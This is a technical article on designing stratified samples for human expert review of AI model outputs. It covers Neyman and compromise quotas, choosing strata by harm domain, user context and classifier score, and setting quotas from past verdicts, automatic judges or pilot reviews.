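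When the weights are in dispute, the team can set quotas using a moderate weight and apply the full weight in the analysis. With quotas based on a weight of 5, the tenfold-weighted failure rate has a standard error of 0.245 points, compared with 0.238 under quotas based on a weight of 10. The weight-5 quotas also reduce the standard error of the unweighted failure rate from 0.097 to 0.075 points.

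A single weight per stratum is too crude if severity varies within the stratum, because a few very severe failures can justify many more reviews. Suppose one in ten of A's failures has a weight of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1. The average weight of a failure is only 1.9, but the standard deviation of a weighted verdict in A rises from 0.40 to 1.43 because it depends on the squares of the weights. With B and C unchanged, A's quota would rise from 312 to about 794.

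### An estimate for every domain

A single failure rate for the whole week is rarely enough, because the people responsible for medical answers, for example, want to know the medical rate. Quotas that are best for estimating the overall rate can leave a small domain with almost no reviews. Suppose stratum B consists of 60,000 outputs on medicine, 24,000 on law and 6,000 on personal finance, each with a failure rate of 1%. The standard deviations are equal, so Neyman allocation divides B's 697 reviews in proportion to size, and finance gets 46. The standard error of the estimated finance failure rate is then 1.47 percentage points, larger than the rate itself.

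Equal allocation gives every domain the same number of reviews. Power allocation, which Bankier proposed in 1988, is less drastic. In its simplest form, it sets quotas in proportion to N_h^q, where the designer picks q between 0 (equal quotas) and 1 (proportional quotas). Keto and Pahkinen credit Costa, Satorra and Ventura (2004) with another compromise, a weighted average of the proportional and equal quotas.

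| Division of B's reviews | Medicine | Law | Finance | Standard error, medicine | Standard error, finance | Standard error, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 465 | 186 | 46 | 0.46 | 1.47 | 0.0574 |
| Power, q = ½ | 358 | 226 | 113 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.0585 |
| Compromise, half and half | 349 | 209 | 139 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.0589 |
| Equal | 233 | 232 | 232 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.0628 |

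The standard errors are in percentage points. Both intermediate methods make the finance estimate much more precise while raising the standard error for the whole week by less than 3%. The team can do better if it knows how precise the finance estimate has to be. For example, a standard error of one point for finance requires 99 reviews. Dividing the other 598 between medicine and law in proportion to size raises the standard error for the whole week to only 0.0579 points.

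A more general approach gives each estimate an explicit priority. Molefe and Clark, in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, describe a method due to Longford that minimises a weighted sum of the squared errors for the areas and for the total. Applied to the stratified estimate, with priority P_h for stratum h and G for the total, it gives

n_h proportional to S_h √(P_h + G W_h²).

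Setting every P_h to zero gives Neyman allocation. Setting G to zero and all the P_h equal makes the quotas proportional to S_h alone, so stratum size no longer matters. Molefe (2022) reports that the best designs in this line of research sometimes assign no sample to the smallest areas, and that simpler designs that sample every area, such as power allocation, come close to the optimum. Those designs can leave an area out because their estimators use a model to borrow information from other areas. The plain stratified estimate has no such model, so it needs reviews in every stratum, which also protects against missing problems in a stratum that no one reviews.

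When failure rates differ widely, the team must also decide whether it wants small errors in percentage points or small errors relative to each rate. Bankier's full rule deals with relative errors by minimising the sum over strata of (X_h^q × relative standard error)², where X_h measures a stratum's size or importance. With q = 0, every stratum's relative error counts equally, and the quotas for A, B and C become about 48, 241 and 1,711. Even then, the standard error in C is 1.7 times its failure rate. Reducing that error to half the failure rate would take about 20,000 reviews in C alone. No division of a 2,000-review budget can give a usable estimate of C's rate, so the team should aim to show that the rate is low and spend the reviews it saves on domains where an estimate is feasible.

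### Whole numbers, minimum quotas and strata reviewed in full

Neyman allocation almost never gives whole-number quotas. With 2,000 reviews and three strata, how the team rounds the quotas hardly matters. Rounding matters more with many strata, such as the 391 in the US Census Bureau's Service Annual Survey. Rounding every quota up could add almost one review per stratum to the total, and rounding to the nearest whole number does not always give the smallest variance.

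Wright (2014), in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification*, avoids rounding altogether. His procedure gives each stratum one review and then assigns the rest one at a time, always to the stratum with the largest value of

N_h S_h / √(n_h(n_h + 1)).

The square of this value is the amount by which one more review in that stratum would reduce the variance of the estimated population total. Each additional review in a stratum reduces the variance by less than the one before, so assigning each review to the stratum with the largest remaining reduction gives the best whole-number quotas. The US House of Representatives uses the same calculation to divide its seats among the states, with population in place of N_h S_h.

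In Wright's example, Neyman allocation divides ten observations among three strata as 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64. Rounding down and giving the two remaining observations to the strata with the largest fractional parts yields 5, 4 and 1, with a variance of 97,013. The one-at-a-time procedure yields 4, 4 and 2, with a lower variance of 94,610. For the review team's 2,000 reviews, both methods yield 312, 697 and 991.

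To apply minimum and maximum quotas, the team starts every stratum at its minimum and stops adding reviews to any stratum that reaches its maximum. Wright recommends at least two reviews per stratum, because a single verdict gives no information about the variation within its stratum. Two reviews are enough to apply the formula, but when failures are rare the team learns very little from them, because both will almost always be passes and the estimated standard deviation will then be zero.

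Neyman allocation can assign a stratum more reviews than it has outputs, so each quota needs a maximum equal to the stratum's size. Suppose a smaller product has 20,000 outputs a week, with the same stratum shares and failure rates. The formula depends on shares, so it still assigns 312 reviews to stratum A, which now contains only 200 outputs. The team should review all 200, so that A adds no sampling error to that week's estimate, and divide the remaining 1,800 reviews between B and C by the same rule, which gives 743 and 1,057. If one of those quotas had also exceeded its stratum's size, the team would have reviewed that stratum in full and repeated the calculation for the rest. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021) prove that this recursive procedure is optimal in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*.

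Assigning reviews one at a time also helps when the team doesn't know how many it will finish. Kadane, in *Optimal dynamic sample allocation among strata*, shows how to order the strata to get the smallest variance for the money spent, wherever the work stops. The idea came from an audit of a government database, where the strata's variances and relative costs were fairly easy to guess but the absolute costs were less certain. In the running example, the team would fix the order before the first verdict, with about three of every 20 reviews in A, seven in B and ten in C. If the experts had completed 912 reviews by Friday in this order, they would have read about 142 outputs in A, 318 in B and 452 in C. The standard error would be 0.085 percentage points, compared with 0.096 for the same number of reviews when they finished the flagged outputs first.

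## Strata built from harm domain, user context and classifier score

The quotas so far assume strata A, B and C, but the choice of strata can matter more than the quotas. Equal quotas in these strata raise the standard error only from 0.057 to 0.062 percentage points. Merging B and C would raise the error to 0.082 points, even with Neyman quotas for the two remaining strata.

Under Neyman allocation, the standard error is Σ W_h S_h / √n, so good strata make Σ W_h S_h small. To do this, their failure rates must differ greatly. Suppose the team splits C into 90,000 outputs from long conversations, where 0.11% fail, and 810,000 others, where 0.01% fail. Because the rates differ elevenfold, the split lowers the standard error of the overall rate by 6%, about as much as 280 extra reviews would. If a third of C instead failed at twice the rate of the rest, splitting off that third would lower the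 standard error by only 0.7%.

The team must also assign every output to a stratum before review, because the stratum shares and selection probabilities both depend on the counts N_h. The assignment doesn't have to be correct, since a medical answer that a classifier puts in stratum C counts as part of C.

Strata should also keep the same meaning from week to week, because the team uses past failure rates to set new quotas. Suppose a retrained classifier flags 20,000 outputs instead of 10,000, and 2,400 of them are failures. The failure rate in stratum A drops from 20% to 12% although the system has not changed. The old quotas no longer fit, and a chart of A's failure rate wrongly suggests that the system improved.

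### Harm domains

A harm domain groups outputs by the kind of damage a failure could do, such as a wrong drug dose or a misstated tenancy right. A pharmacist can't judge a tenancy answer, so the team has to know in advance how many reviews each specialism must supply, which it can do by setting a quota for each domain. Organisations often have to report by domain as well. Liu explains that YouTube wants a separate violation rate for each policy area, and that uniform samples usually contained no violations of the rarer policies.

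Domains can also separate outputs with very different failure rates. In the example, 1% of unflagged high-stakes outputs fail, fifty times the rate in C. People define the domains, so a domain's meaning changes only when someone rewrites the policy.

The weak point of this design is assigning outputs to strata, which a classifier has to do because nobody can sort a million outputs by hand. Suppose the classifier misses a tenth of the outputs in B, so that 9,000 outputs, with their 90 failures, end up in C. The standard error for the whole week rises from 0.057 to 0.062 points, an increase the team could accept, but B's total now undercounts unflagged high-stakes failures by a tenth. To correct this, experts can record the true domain of every output they read, and the team can add up the weights across strata, as it did for outputs in Spanish. The correction is noisy because each misplaced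 failure that a reviewer finds in C represents about 900 others.

Some outputs belong to two domains, such as an answer about a parent's medication in a custody dispute. Strata can't overlap, so the team needs an order of priority, for example medicine before law.

### User context

User context covers who is using the system and how, including signs of the user's age, the language, the product used to reach the model, the length of the conversation and the model's access to tools such as a web browser. Context affects how much harm a failure does. A 13-year-old may act on advice that an adult would ignore, and a model with access to a company's files can delete some by mistake rather than only give a wrong answer.

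Server logs usually record the product, conversation length and available tools for every output. Age is much harder to determine because some users give a false age and others give none, so the provider has to rely on a model's guess. Users of unknown age need their own stratum.

Privacy restrictions can exclude outputs from the sample. Meta measures violations on surfaces that account for more than 90% of views on Facebook and Instagram, but it leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Most chatbot traffic is more like those private conversations than a public feed. If a business customer forbids the provider from reading its outputs, the provider can still count them, but the provider's estimate describes only the remaining traffic.

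Context often does little to separate failures from passes. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested several kinds of strata, with proportional quotas, for estimating how often a classifier is wrong in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. On 30,000 credit records, strata based on one customer attribute reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 1.11 compared with random sampling, but the uncertainty was 0.14, so there may have been no gain. For a classifier of small photographs, strata based on brightness reduced the error by a factor of 1.01 with 200 labels and 1.21 with 750.

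The better reason to stratify by context is to report on a particular group. If known minors account for 2% of C, or 18,000 outputs, only about 20 of C's 991 reviews will cover their outputs. A team that has to report on minors should give them their own quota, even if their failure rate is close to everyone else's.

### Risk scores

A classifier's risk score usually separates failures best, because its developers trained it to do so. An automatic judge's grade can serve the same purpose. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues had three language models grade how relevant documents were to search queries, then looked for features that predicted when a grade was wrong. The best single predictor was the grade itself, which scored between 0.21 and 0.62 across the nine combinations of model and document collection,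 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction. The probability the model assigned to its grade scored between 0.03 and 0.26.

The grades also made good strata. For one model, researchers needed about 1,045 human judgments to estimate the average size of its errors within 0.05 under simple random sampling, but 246 when they used its three grades as strata. Adding the probability as a second feature often reduced the number further, though less consistently.

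In another test, Merlo and colleagues estimated the chance-corrected agreement between people and a model that had called over 85% of the documents irrelevant. Sampling from two strata required 3,025 judgments, while simple random sampling required 1,298. Their estimator needs a fair number of judgments from every stratum, but their procedure chose strata in proportion to size, so judgments from the small strata accumulated slowly. A review team whose stratum C holds 90% of outputs could have the same problem unless it sets the quotas for its small strata directly.

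The best score also depends on whether the team wants to find failures quickly or estimate accuracy. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared seven scores on 17 models that classify computer code. Scores based on a model's uncertainty found failures sooner, while scores based on how unusual the model's internal activations were for an input gave more dependable estimates of accuracy. Results varied considerably between tasks. The study left out code generation, partly because confidence in a single label has no direct equivalent for a long text. A team that reviews written answers has the same difficulty, which is one reason to use a separate classifier or judge.

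Any risk score carries its classifier's errors into the strata. Failures the classifier can't recognise receive low scores and end up in stratum C, where reviewers read one output in 908. Scores are also the least stable of the three bases for stratifying, because developers often retrain classifiers and each new version moves outputs between strata.

### Why the team cannot cross all three

Combining all the variables can create too many strata to review adequately. Ten harm domains, three age groups (adult, minor and unknown), four language groups, two levels of tool access and five score bins make 10 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 1,200 cells. With 2,000 reviews, each cell gets 1.7 on average, and Wright's minimum of two per stratum would require 2,400. Even two reviews per cell would reveal little, because in a cell where 1% of outputs fail, reviewers need about 300 reviews for a 95% chance of seeing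 at least one failure.

The team took a simpler approach with its own strata. Dividing outputs by whether the classifier flagged them and whether their domain is high-stakes would give four cells. The team merged the two flagged cells into stratum A, because a flag already indicates high risk in any domain. It kept the domain split only for unflagged outputs, where the split makes a fiftyfold difference. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro similarly merged very small strata into the neighbour with the closest median score.

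Features not worth stratifying by can still define groups for reporting, as Dobi and colleagues do with Pinterest's single daily sample. A group has to be a stratum only if it is small and needs a guaranteed number of reviews.

### Cutting a score into bins

A score has no natural strata, so the team must choose the number of bins and their cutoffs. Suppose a classifier scores the week's million outputs from 0 to 100, and the same 3,080 failures are distributed as follows.

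| Score | Outputs | Square root of outputs | Running total of roots | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 360,000 | 600 | 600 | 0.007% |
| 10–20 | 250,000 | 500 | 1,100 | 0.02% |
| 20–30 | 160,000 | 400 | 1,500 | 0.04% |
| 30–40 | 90,000 | 300 | 1,800 | 0.1% |
| 40–50 | 62,500 | 250 | 2,050 | 0.24% |
| 50–60 | 40,000 | 200 | 2,250 | 0.6% |
| 60–70 | 22,500 | 150 | 2,400 | 1.6% |
| 70–80 | 10,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 6% |
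| 80–90 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,550 | 20% |
| 90–100 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,600 | 40% |

Survey statisticians usually use the cumulative-root-frequency rule, which Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published in 1959. The team divides the score into many narrow classes, takes the square root of the number of outputs in each, adds up the roots from the lowest class to the highest, and cuts the running total into equal parts. For five strata and the total of 2,600, the ideal cuts are at 520, 1,040, 1,560 and 2,080. The nearest class boundaries are at 600, 1,100, 1,500 and 2,050, which correspond to scores of 10, 20, 30 and 50.

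The rule follows from Neyman allocation. If a bin of width d is narrow enough that the density of scores, f, is nearly constant inside it, the bin's share of the population is f × d and the standard deviation of its scores is proportional to d. Its contribution to Σ W_h S_h is therefore proportional to f × d², which is the square of √f × d. The sum of √f × d over all the bins is nearly the same wherever the cuts are. A sum of squares whose roots have a fixed total is smallest when the roots are equal, so the best cuts give every bin the same √f × d.

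Hedlin, in *A Procedure for Stratification by an Extended Ekman Rule*, lists this method among those that give variances close to the lowest possible. However, *Strata Boundary Determination*, a US Census Bureau working paper, notes that the method assumes a continuous distribution and a negligible finite-population correction. The result also depends on the initial number of narrow classes, and according to the manual page for *strata.rule* in the statistical software R, no theory shows how to choose that number.

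For rare failures there is a bigger problem. The derivation minimises the variance of an estimate of the average score, but the team wants the average verdict, which is 0 or 1. With Neyman quotas and 2,000 reviews, different cuts give these standard errors:

| Strata | Standard error of the failure rate (points) |
|---|---|
| None (simple random sample) | 0.124 |
| Five bins with 200,000 outputs each | 0.078 |
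| Five bins by the Dalenius–Hodges rule | 0.067 |
| Three bins, cut at 40 and 70 | 0.065 |
| Five bins of equal width | 0.061 |
| All ten classes | 0.059 |

Three well-placed bins do better than the five from the Dalenius–Hodges rule. That rule makes three of its four cuts at scores of 30 or below, where very few outputs fail, and its top bin combines outputs with failure rates from 0.6% to 40%. Bins of equal size are even worse because the top one holds 200,000 outputs. Equal widths work well here because the failure rate rises two- to fourfold from each class to the next. A score without this pattern would need different cuts, so the team should compare a few options using failure rates from earlier weeks. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) describes several candidates, including equal sizes, equal widths, a cube-root version of the Dalenius–Hodges rule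 and clustering algorithms that group similar scores.

Going from five bins to ten lowers the error by only 3%. This agrees with the textbook advice Liu collects. William Cochran recommended no more than six or seven strata, and Ray Chambers and Robert Clark saw little gain beyond five to ten. As a practical test, Liu adds that every stratum should contain enough violations and enough passes. If two strata with different sampling rates have produced no violations, merging them loses nothing and evens out their weights.

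Coarse bins also keep more outputs in the same stratum when developers retrain the classifier. Suppose a new version randomly moves every output up or down the ranking by one percentile. About 1% of outputs then cross each cut between bins, so about 4% change stratum with five equal-sized bins, which have four cuts, and about 49% with 50 bins. Liu values this stability because YouTube combines samples from different days, which different versions of the classifier may have scored.

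### How YouTube and Meta use strata

YouTube's design, as Liu described it in 2019, sets the sampling rate at each classifier score using an estimate of the violation rate at that score. Among videos with equal views, the best sampling rate rises with the square root of that estimate. For strata, Liu uses Neyman's version of the rule, which gives almost the same rates when violations are rare.

The raw score is often a poor estimate of the violation rate. Developers commonly train such classifiers on data with extra violations added, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half the videos with that score break the rules. YouTube can instead calibrate the score against past verdicts, reweighted to account for how reviewers sampled the videos. One method calculates a violation rate for each bin of scores, but if a low-scoring bin has produced no violations so far, its estimated rate is zero and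 the formula would never sample it again. Another method fits a smooth curve through all the scores, which extends the pattern at high scores to low scores, where reviewers have found almost no violations. Both methods rely on past verdicts, but people who upload forbidden videos adapt to the classifier, so Liu suggests giving recent verdicts more weight.

This design narrowed YouTube's intervals by 30%, which would have taken about twice as many reviews with simple random sampling. The threefold rise in violations would have narrowed them by 42% if every violation had carried the same weight. The gain was smaller partly because a few violations from low-scoring videos count for much more than the rest.

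Meta stratifies by context, such as whether a view took place in Groups or Feed, but only for certain types of violation. It also doesn't sample every part of Facebook and Instagram for every type of violation. Context is easy to use because Meta knows where each view took place, and retraining a classifier doesn't change that location. Meta's description shows that a large platform uses the method, but it doesn't give quotas, the number of strata or any measured gain, so readers can't tell from it how well the method works there.

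### Pinterest's continuous alternative

Pinterest doesn't divide the score into bins at all. In its 2026 system, the chance of selecting an item is proportional to

C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is the number of views, s is the risk score and ε is the small constant that keeps every chance above zero. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. With γ = 0, the system would sample by views alone.

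Dobi and colleagues compared the two settings over a year of daily samples. Using the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The review team's Neyman quotas have a similar effect, yielding about 70 failures compared with six in a simple random sample. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra violations narrowed its intervals.

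A simulation gives some indication. Dobi and colleagues created 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules, and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000.

| Score exponent γ | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | about 1.85 times the width at γ = 1 |
| 1 | 1.9% | about 46% narrower than at γ = 0 |
| 2 | not stated | about 15% narrower than at γ = 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times the width at γ = 1 |

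At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample consists of violations, but the estimate is worse than with no score because violations with low scores almost never enter the sample and have a very large weight when they do. In this simulation, the odds that an item breaks the rules rise with s/(1 − s) to the power of 4.5. By the square-root rule, the best sampling rate should therefore rise with roughly half that power, or 2.25, as long as violations are rare. An exponent of 2 is close to this at low scores, while 4 is much higher.

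In practice, a team doesn't know the true exponent, and setting it too high is much worse than setting it too low. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations. This resembles the choice between proportional and Neyman quotas, where a compromise between the two loses little precision.

They also tested what happens when a score deteriorates, as it might when a classifier goes out of date, by making the scores of violating and harmless items overlap more, with γ = 1. Moderate deterioration widened the intervals by 27% and severe deterioration by 63%, as the share of violations in the sample fell from 1.9% to 1.2% and then 0.8%. The average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate throughout. Kish's effective sample size barely changed, so a team that monitored only that figure would have missed the problem.

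When Pinterest updates its classifier, it samples with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within sampling error. A review team that uses strata could run the same check for a week. It would have to split its review budget between the two samples, so the check would detect only large discrepancies, such as those caused by a mistake in the weights.

### Scores within strata

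Stratified importance sampling, which Marsigli and Lopez de Haro adapt from financial and engineering simulations, uses both strata and continuous scores. The team gives each stratum a fixed quota and is more likely to select high-scoring outputs within it. The team then weights each verdict by the inverse of the output's chance of selection and combines the strata by their shares as usual.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested this on six classification datasets with known correct labels, so they could compare each estimate with the true value. Error rates ranged from 0.44% on a proprietary dataset of 342,035 records to nearly 19% on the credit records and photographs. The table shows how many times smaller the mean squared error was than under simple random sampling. A value of 2 means random sampling would need about twice as many labels to be as accurate.

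| Dataset | Labels | Strata only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (Digits) | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
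| Proprietary | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

Combining strata with scores usually works best, and it helps most when one of the two works poorly alone. On the breast cancer data, scores alone were slightly worse than random sampling, but scores within strata were clearly better. Several differences are small compared with their uncertainty, including both rows in which scores alone do better by less than 10%. The exponent applied to the score also varied from 0.25 to 0.8 between these results, and a team without labels would not know which value to choose.

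Marsigli and Lopez de Haro use proportional quotas because nobody knows the variances within strata before labelling. Sampling by score alone can shift reviews from safe strata to risky ones, and their theory shows that proportional quotas have the drawback of preventing this. Combining quotas with scores therefore beats using scores alone only if the benefit of fixing each stratum's share of the sample outweighs the loss of this flexibility.

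Proportional quotas give stratum A only 20 reviews. If the scores within A carried no further information, that stratum alone would contribute 0.089 points of standard error, more than the 0.057 points for the whole week under Neyman quotas. A team with verdicts from earlier weeks should therefore combine scores with Neyman quotas.

Labels collected during sampling can also improve how later items are selected. On MNIST, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested an adaptive form of score-based sampling that updates the chances of selection as labels arrive. With 100 labels, it reduced the error by a factor of 10.3, compared with 9.0 for using scores within strata. With 1,400 labels, the factors were 12.8 and 9.3. On the breast cancer data, with only a few dozen labels to learn from, adaptive methods had at most a narrow advantage.

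## Setting quotas when failure rates are unknown

The Neyman quotas of 312, 697 and 991 depend on failure rates that a real team doesn't know. To divide its reviews well, the team needs the standard deviation of verdicts in each stratum, which it can learn only by reviewing outputs. The problem is worst in stratum C, which should get about half the budget but rarely yields a failure.

A rough estimate of the failure rate is enough. Suppose the team knows the failure rates in A and B, guesses the rate in C, where the true rate is 0.02%, and applies Neyman allocation using the guess.

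| Guessed failure rate in C | Quota in A | Quota in B | Quota in C | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002% | 562 | 1,259 | 179 | 0.100 |
| 0.002% | 471 | 1,055 | 474 | 0.067 |
| 0.005% | 414 | 927 | 659 | 0.061 |
| 0.02% (correct) | 312 | 697 | 991 | 0.057 |
| 0.08% | 208 | 466 | 1,326 | 0.061 |
| 0.2% | 150 | 337 | 1,513 | 0.067 |
| 2% | 58 | 129 | 1,813 | 0.099 |

A failure-rate guess that is off by a factor of four raises the standard error by 6%, and one off by a factor of ten raises it by 17%. These increases are small because the quotas vary with the square root of the failure rate. The guess would have to be off by a factor of about 200 to give a larger standard error than proportional quotas, which give 0.116 points.

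The guess must not be zero, though, even if reviewers have found no failures so far, because C would then get no reviews.

### Past reviews

The verdicts from earlier weeks are the cheapest source of information. The team can use them as follows:

1. For each stratum, add up the reviews and the failures from earlier weeks that used the same strata and the same standard.
2. Add half a failure to the failures and one to the reviews, then divide to get a rate p that is never zero.
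3. Calculate √(p(1 − p)) for each stratum and apply Neyman allocation.
4. Raise any quota that falls below the minimum.

The small addition in step 2 is a common statistical correction based on a prior distribution proposed by Harold Jeffreys. Last week, experts found 62 failures in 312 reviews in A, 7 in 697 in B and none in 991 in C. The corrected rates are 20.0%, 1.07% and 0.05%, which give quotas of 239, 554 and 1,207. The corrected rate for C is two and a half times the true rate, but the standard error with these quotas is 0.059 points, close to the minimum of 0.057.

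Extra weeks improve the estimate for C slowly. Ten weeks with 991 reviews each in C would yield about two failures, with a one in seven chance of none. A team with only 50 reviews in C and no failures would get a corrected rate of about 1%, fifty times too high. That overestimate moves the quotas towards proportional allocation, so it wastes reviews but does not leave C unread.

Past rates can also be out of date. Liu and colleagues tested sampling methods and recommend proportional quotas as a starting point. They advise teams to use past verdicts made with a judge, review instructions and budget as close as possible to the current ones. An outdated rate only makes the estimate less precise. If a new version of the system failed ten times as often in C, the old quotas would give a standard error 13% above the lowest possible.

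### An automatic judge's predicted uncertainty

A team with no past reviews can use an automatic judge that gives each output i a probability s_i of being a failure. The team scores every output, averages the scores in each stratum to get s̄, and uses √(s̄(1 − s̄)) in place of the unknown standard deviation of the verdicts. If the judge's probabilities were correct, the variance of verdicts in a stratum would be the average of the individual variances, s_i(1 − s_i), plus the variance of s_i between outputs, which adds up to s̄(1 − s̄).

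For rare failures, the most important number is the average score in the large, low-risk stratum. Suppose the judge is right on average in A and B but gives C an average score of 0.5%, which is 25 times too high. The quotas become 104, 234 and 1,662, and the standard error is 0.077 points, a third above the minimum but well below the 0.116 points of proportional quotas.

In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Fisch, Maynez and colleagues proposed setting quotas from a judge's confidence. Liu and colleagues tested a version of this idea on four collections of outputs that people had already judged. They hid the human judgments and revealed only those that each sampling method selected, so they could compare every estimate with the true average.

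Three of the collections record which of two responses people preferred: 648 pairs from AlpacaFarm, 2,870 from Chatbot Arena and 2,017 from HelpSteer3. The fourth, AttributedQA, contains 19 systems' answers to the same 1,000 questions, with human verdicts on whether the cited source supports each answer. Two language models, Mistral and Qwen, scored the preference pairs, and AutoAIS, an existing scorer, scored the AttributedQA answers. In the main experiments, Liu and colleagues revealed a quarter of the human judgments, or 162 for AlpacaFarm and 250 for each AttributedQA system. They sorted outputs into ten bins by score, separately for each task type or group of opposing models where a collection had such groups.

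Compared with proportional quotas in the same bins, judge-based quotas lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems, but the effects ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. For preferences, the effects ranged from a 7.1% reduction to a 3.9% increase.

For the system with the largest improvement, human verdicts did not vary in the five lowest-scoring bins. Moving reviews out of those bins lost no precision there and made the other estimates more precise. For the system with the largest increase in error, people judged 77% of the answers in the highest-scoring bin to be supported, so the standard deviation was 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5. The judge had given almost all of those answers scores near 1, which implied hardly any variation, so the rule cut the bin's quota from 25 reviews to five. With 100 answers in the bin, that cut multiplied the bin's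 contribution to the variance by more than six.

The method appears to do worse in general when judges are overconfident. When Liu and colleagues made the judges' probabilities more extreme, so that 0.8 became 0.94, the error rose in 26 of 27 comparisons. Making them less extreme, so that 0.8 became 0.67, lowered the error in 20 of 27. A review team faces the same risk in stratum C, where a judge is likely to be very confident that outputs are fine. An average score of 0.0002% would leave C with only 179 reviews. The team can set a lower limit on the average score for any stratum, or use quotas halfway between the judge-based and proportional ones.

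*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such protection into the formula. The method uses semantic entropy instead of a judge's probabilities, which are hard to obtain for long written answers. A smaller and cheaper model, the surrogate, answers each question ten times. The method groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy as −Σ q log q, where q is the share of answers in each group. Entropy is zero if all ten answers agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings.

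Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four of equal size. Within each stratum, the method averages the share of answers that belong to the largest group, which gives a number c_h between 0 and 1. The quotas are then

n_h proportional to N_h × (√(c_h(1 − c_h)) + δ),

with δ = 0.75. The constant δ prevents a stratum where the surrogate always agrees with itself from losing nearly all its reviews, since a model can be consistently wrong.

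The experiments used four benchmarks with 198 to 12,032 questions. With 70 labels, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. These gains reflect both the stratification and the unequal quotas. Stratification may well account for most of them, because the square root cannot exceed 0.5, which limits any stratum's sampling fraction to five-thirds of another's. The benchmarks have known correct answers, so the experiments did not test expert judgment of open-ended responses.

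A review team would need a constant much smaller than 0.75, because the constant has to be small compared with the standard deviations in the riskier strata, and those are far below 0.75 when failures are rare. Even if the team knew every standard deviation in the running example, adding 0.75 to each would give quotas of about 30, 197 and 1,773 and a standard error of 0.102 points. With δ = 0.01, the standard error would be 0.059 points.

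Some methods go further and use the judge's uncertainty to choose individual outputs. Liu and colleagues tested one such method, RobustASI, on the 19 AttributedQA systems. Its error was lower than that of uniform sampling with the same pilot and estimator for 18 systems, but lower than that of proportional sampling from ten score bins for only four. Comparing a complicated method only with uniform sampling can therefore make it look more useful than it is.

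### A pilot and the reuse of its verdicts

Instead of relying on the judge's guess, the team can run a pilot in which experts review a first batch of outputs. The team uses these reviews to estimate the standard deviation in each stratum, then divides the remaining reviews based on the estimates. Liu and colleagues, citing Cai and Rafi's *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2024), warn that small pilots can produce unstable quotas.

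Pilot estimates are extremely unstable when failures are rare. A pilot of 400 reviews with proportional quotas would include 4 outputs from A, 36 from B and 360 from C. It has about a one in four chance of finding no failures at all and only about a one in 80 chance of finding at least one in every stratum. An equal pilot, with about 133 reviews in each stratum, is better. It finds about 27 failures in A, and at least one in B roughly three times out of four. But it still finds none in C more than 97% of the time, so it mostly provides information about the strata the team already understood best. Adding half a failure to C's count of zero would give a rate of 0.37%, and if the pilot estimated A and B correctly, the final standard error would be about 0.073 points.

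Averaging all the verdicts in a stratum, including the pilot's, biases the final estimate when the pilot has influenced the quota. Suppose experts review a pilot of 100 outputs from stratum B, where the true failure rate is 1%. If they find no failures, the team adds 100 more reviews, and if they find any, it adds 900. The pilot then makes up half of the final sample if it had no failures, but only a tenth if it had any. Low pilot results therefore get more weight than high ones, and the estimate averages 0.85% instead of 1%.

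Liu and colleagues compared three ways to combine the verdicts:

- **Pooling** averages all the verdicts in a stratum, as in the example above.
- **Completion** counts the pilot's outputs only as themselves and uses the later reviews to estimate everything else in the stratum. It is unbiased because the later sample is random whatever the pilot found.
- **Composite** takes a weighted average of the pilot's failure rate and the Completion estimate, with weights that the team fixes before the pilot. It is also unbiased.

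Completion wastes most of the pilot when the stratum is large. With proportional quotas, it multiplies the mean squared error by (1 − P/N)/(1 − P/L), where P is the number of pilot reviews, L the total number of reviews and N the population size. It raised the error by 19% in the experiments, which used a fifth of the reviews for the pilot. With a pilot of 400 out of 2,000 reviews from a million outputs, completion would raise the error by 25%, about as much as discarding the 400 verdicts.

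The pilot rule in these experiments set each bin's quota according to how much the judge's errors varied there, with a square root to moderate the differences. These learned quotas gave lower error than a single proportional sample of the same total size for 14 of the 19 AttributedQA systems with Pooling, one with Composite and none with Completion. Pooling gave the lowest errors despite a bias of up to 1.83 percentage points.

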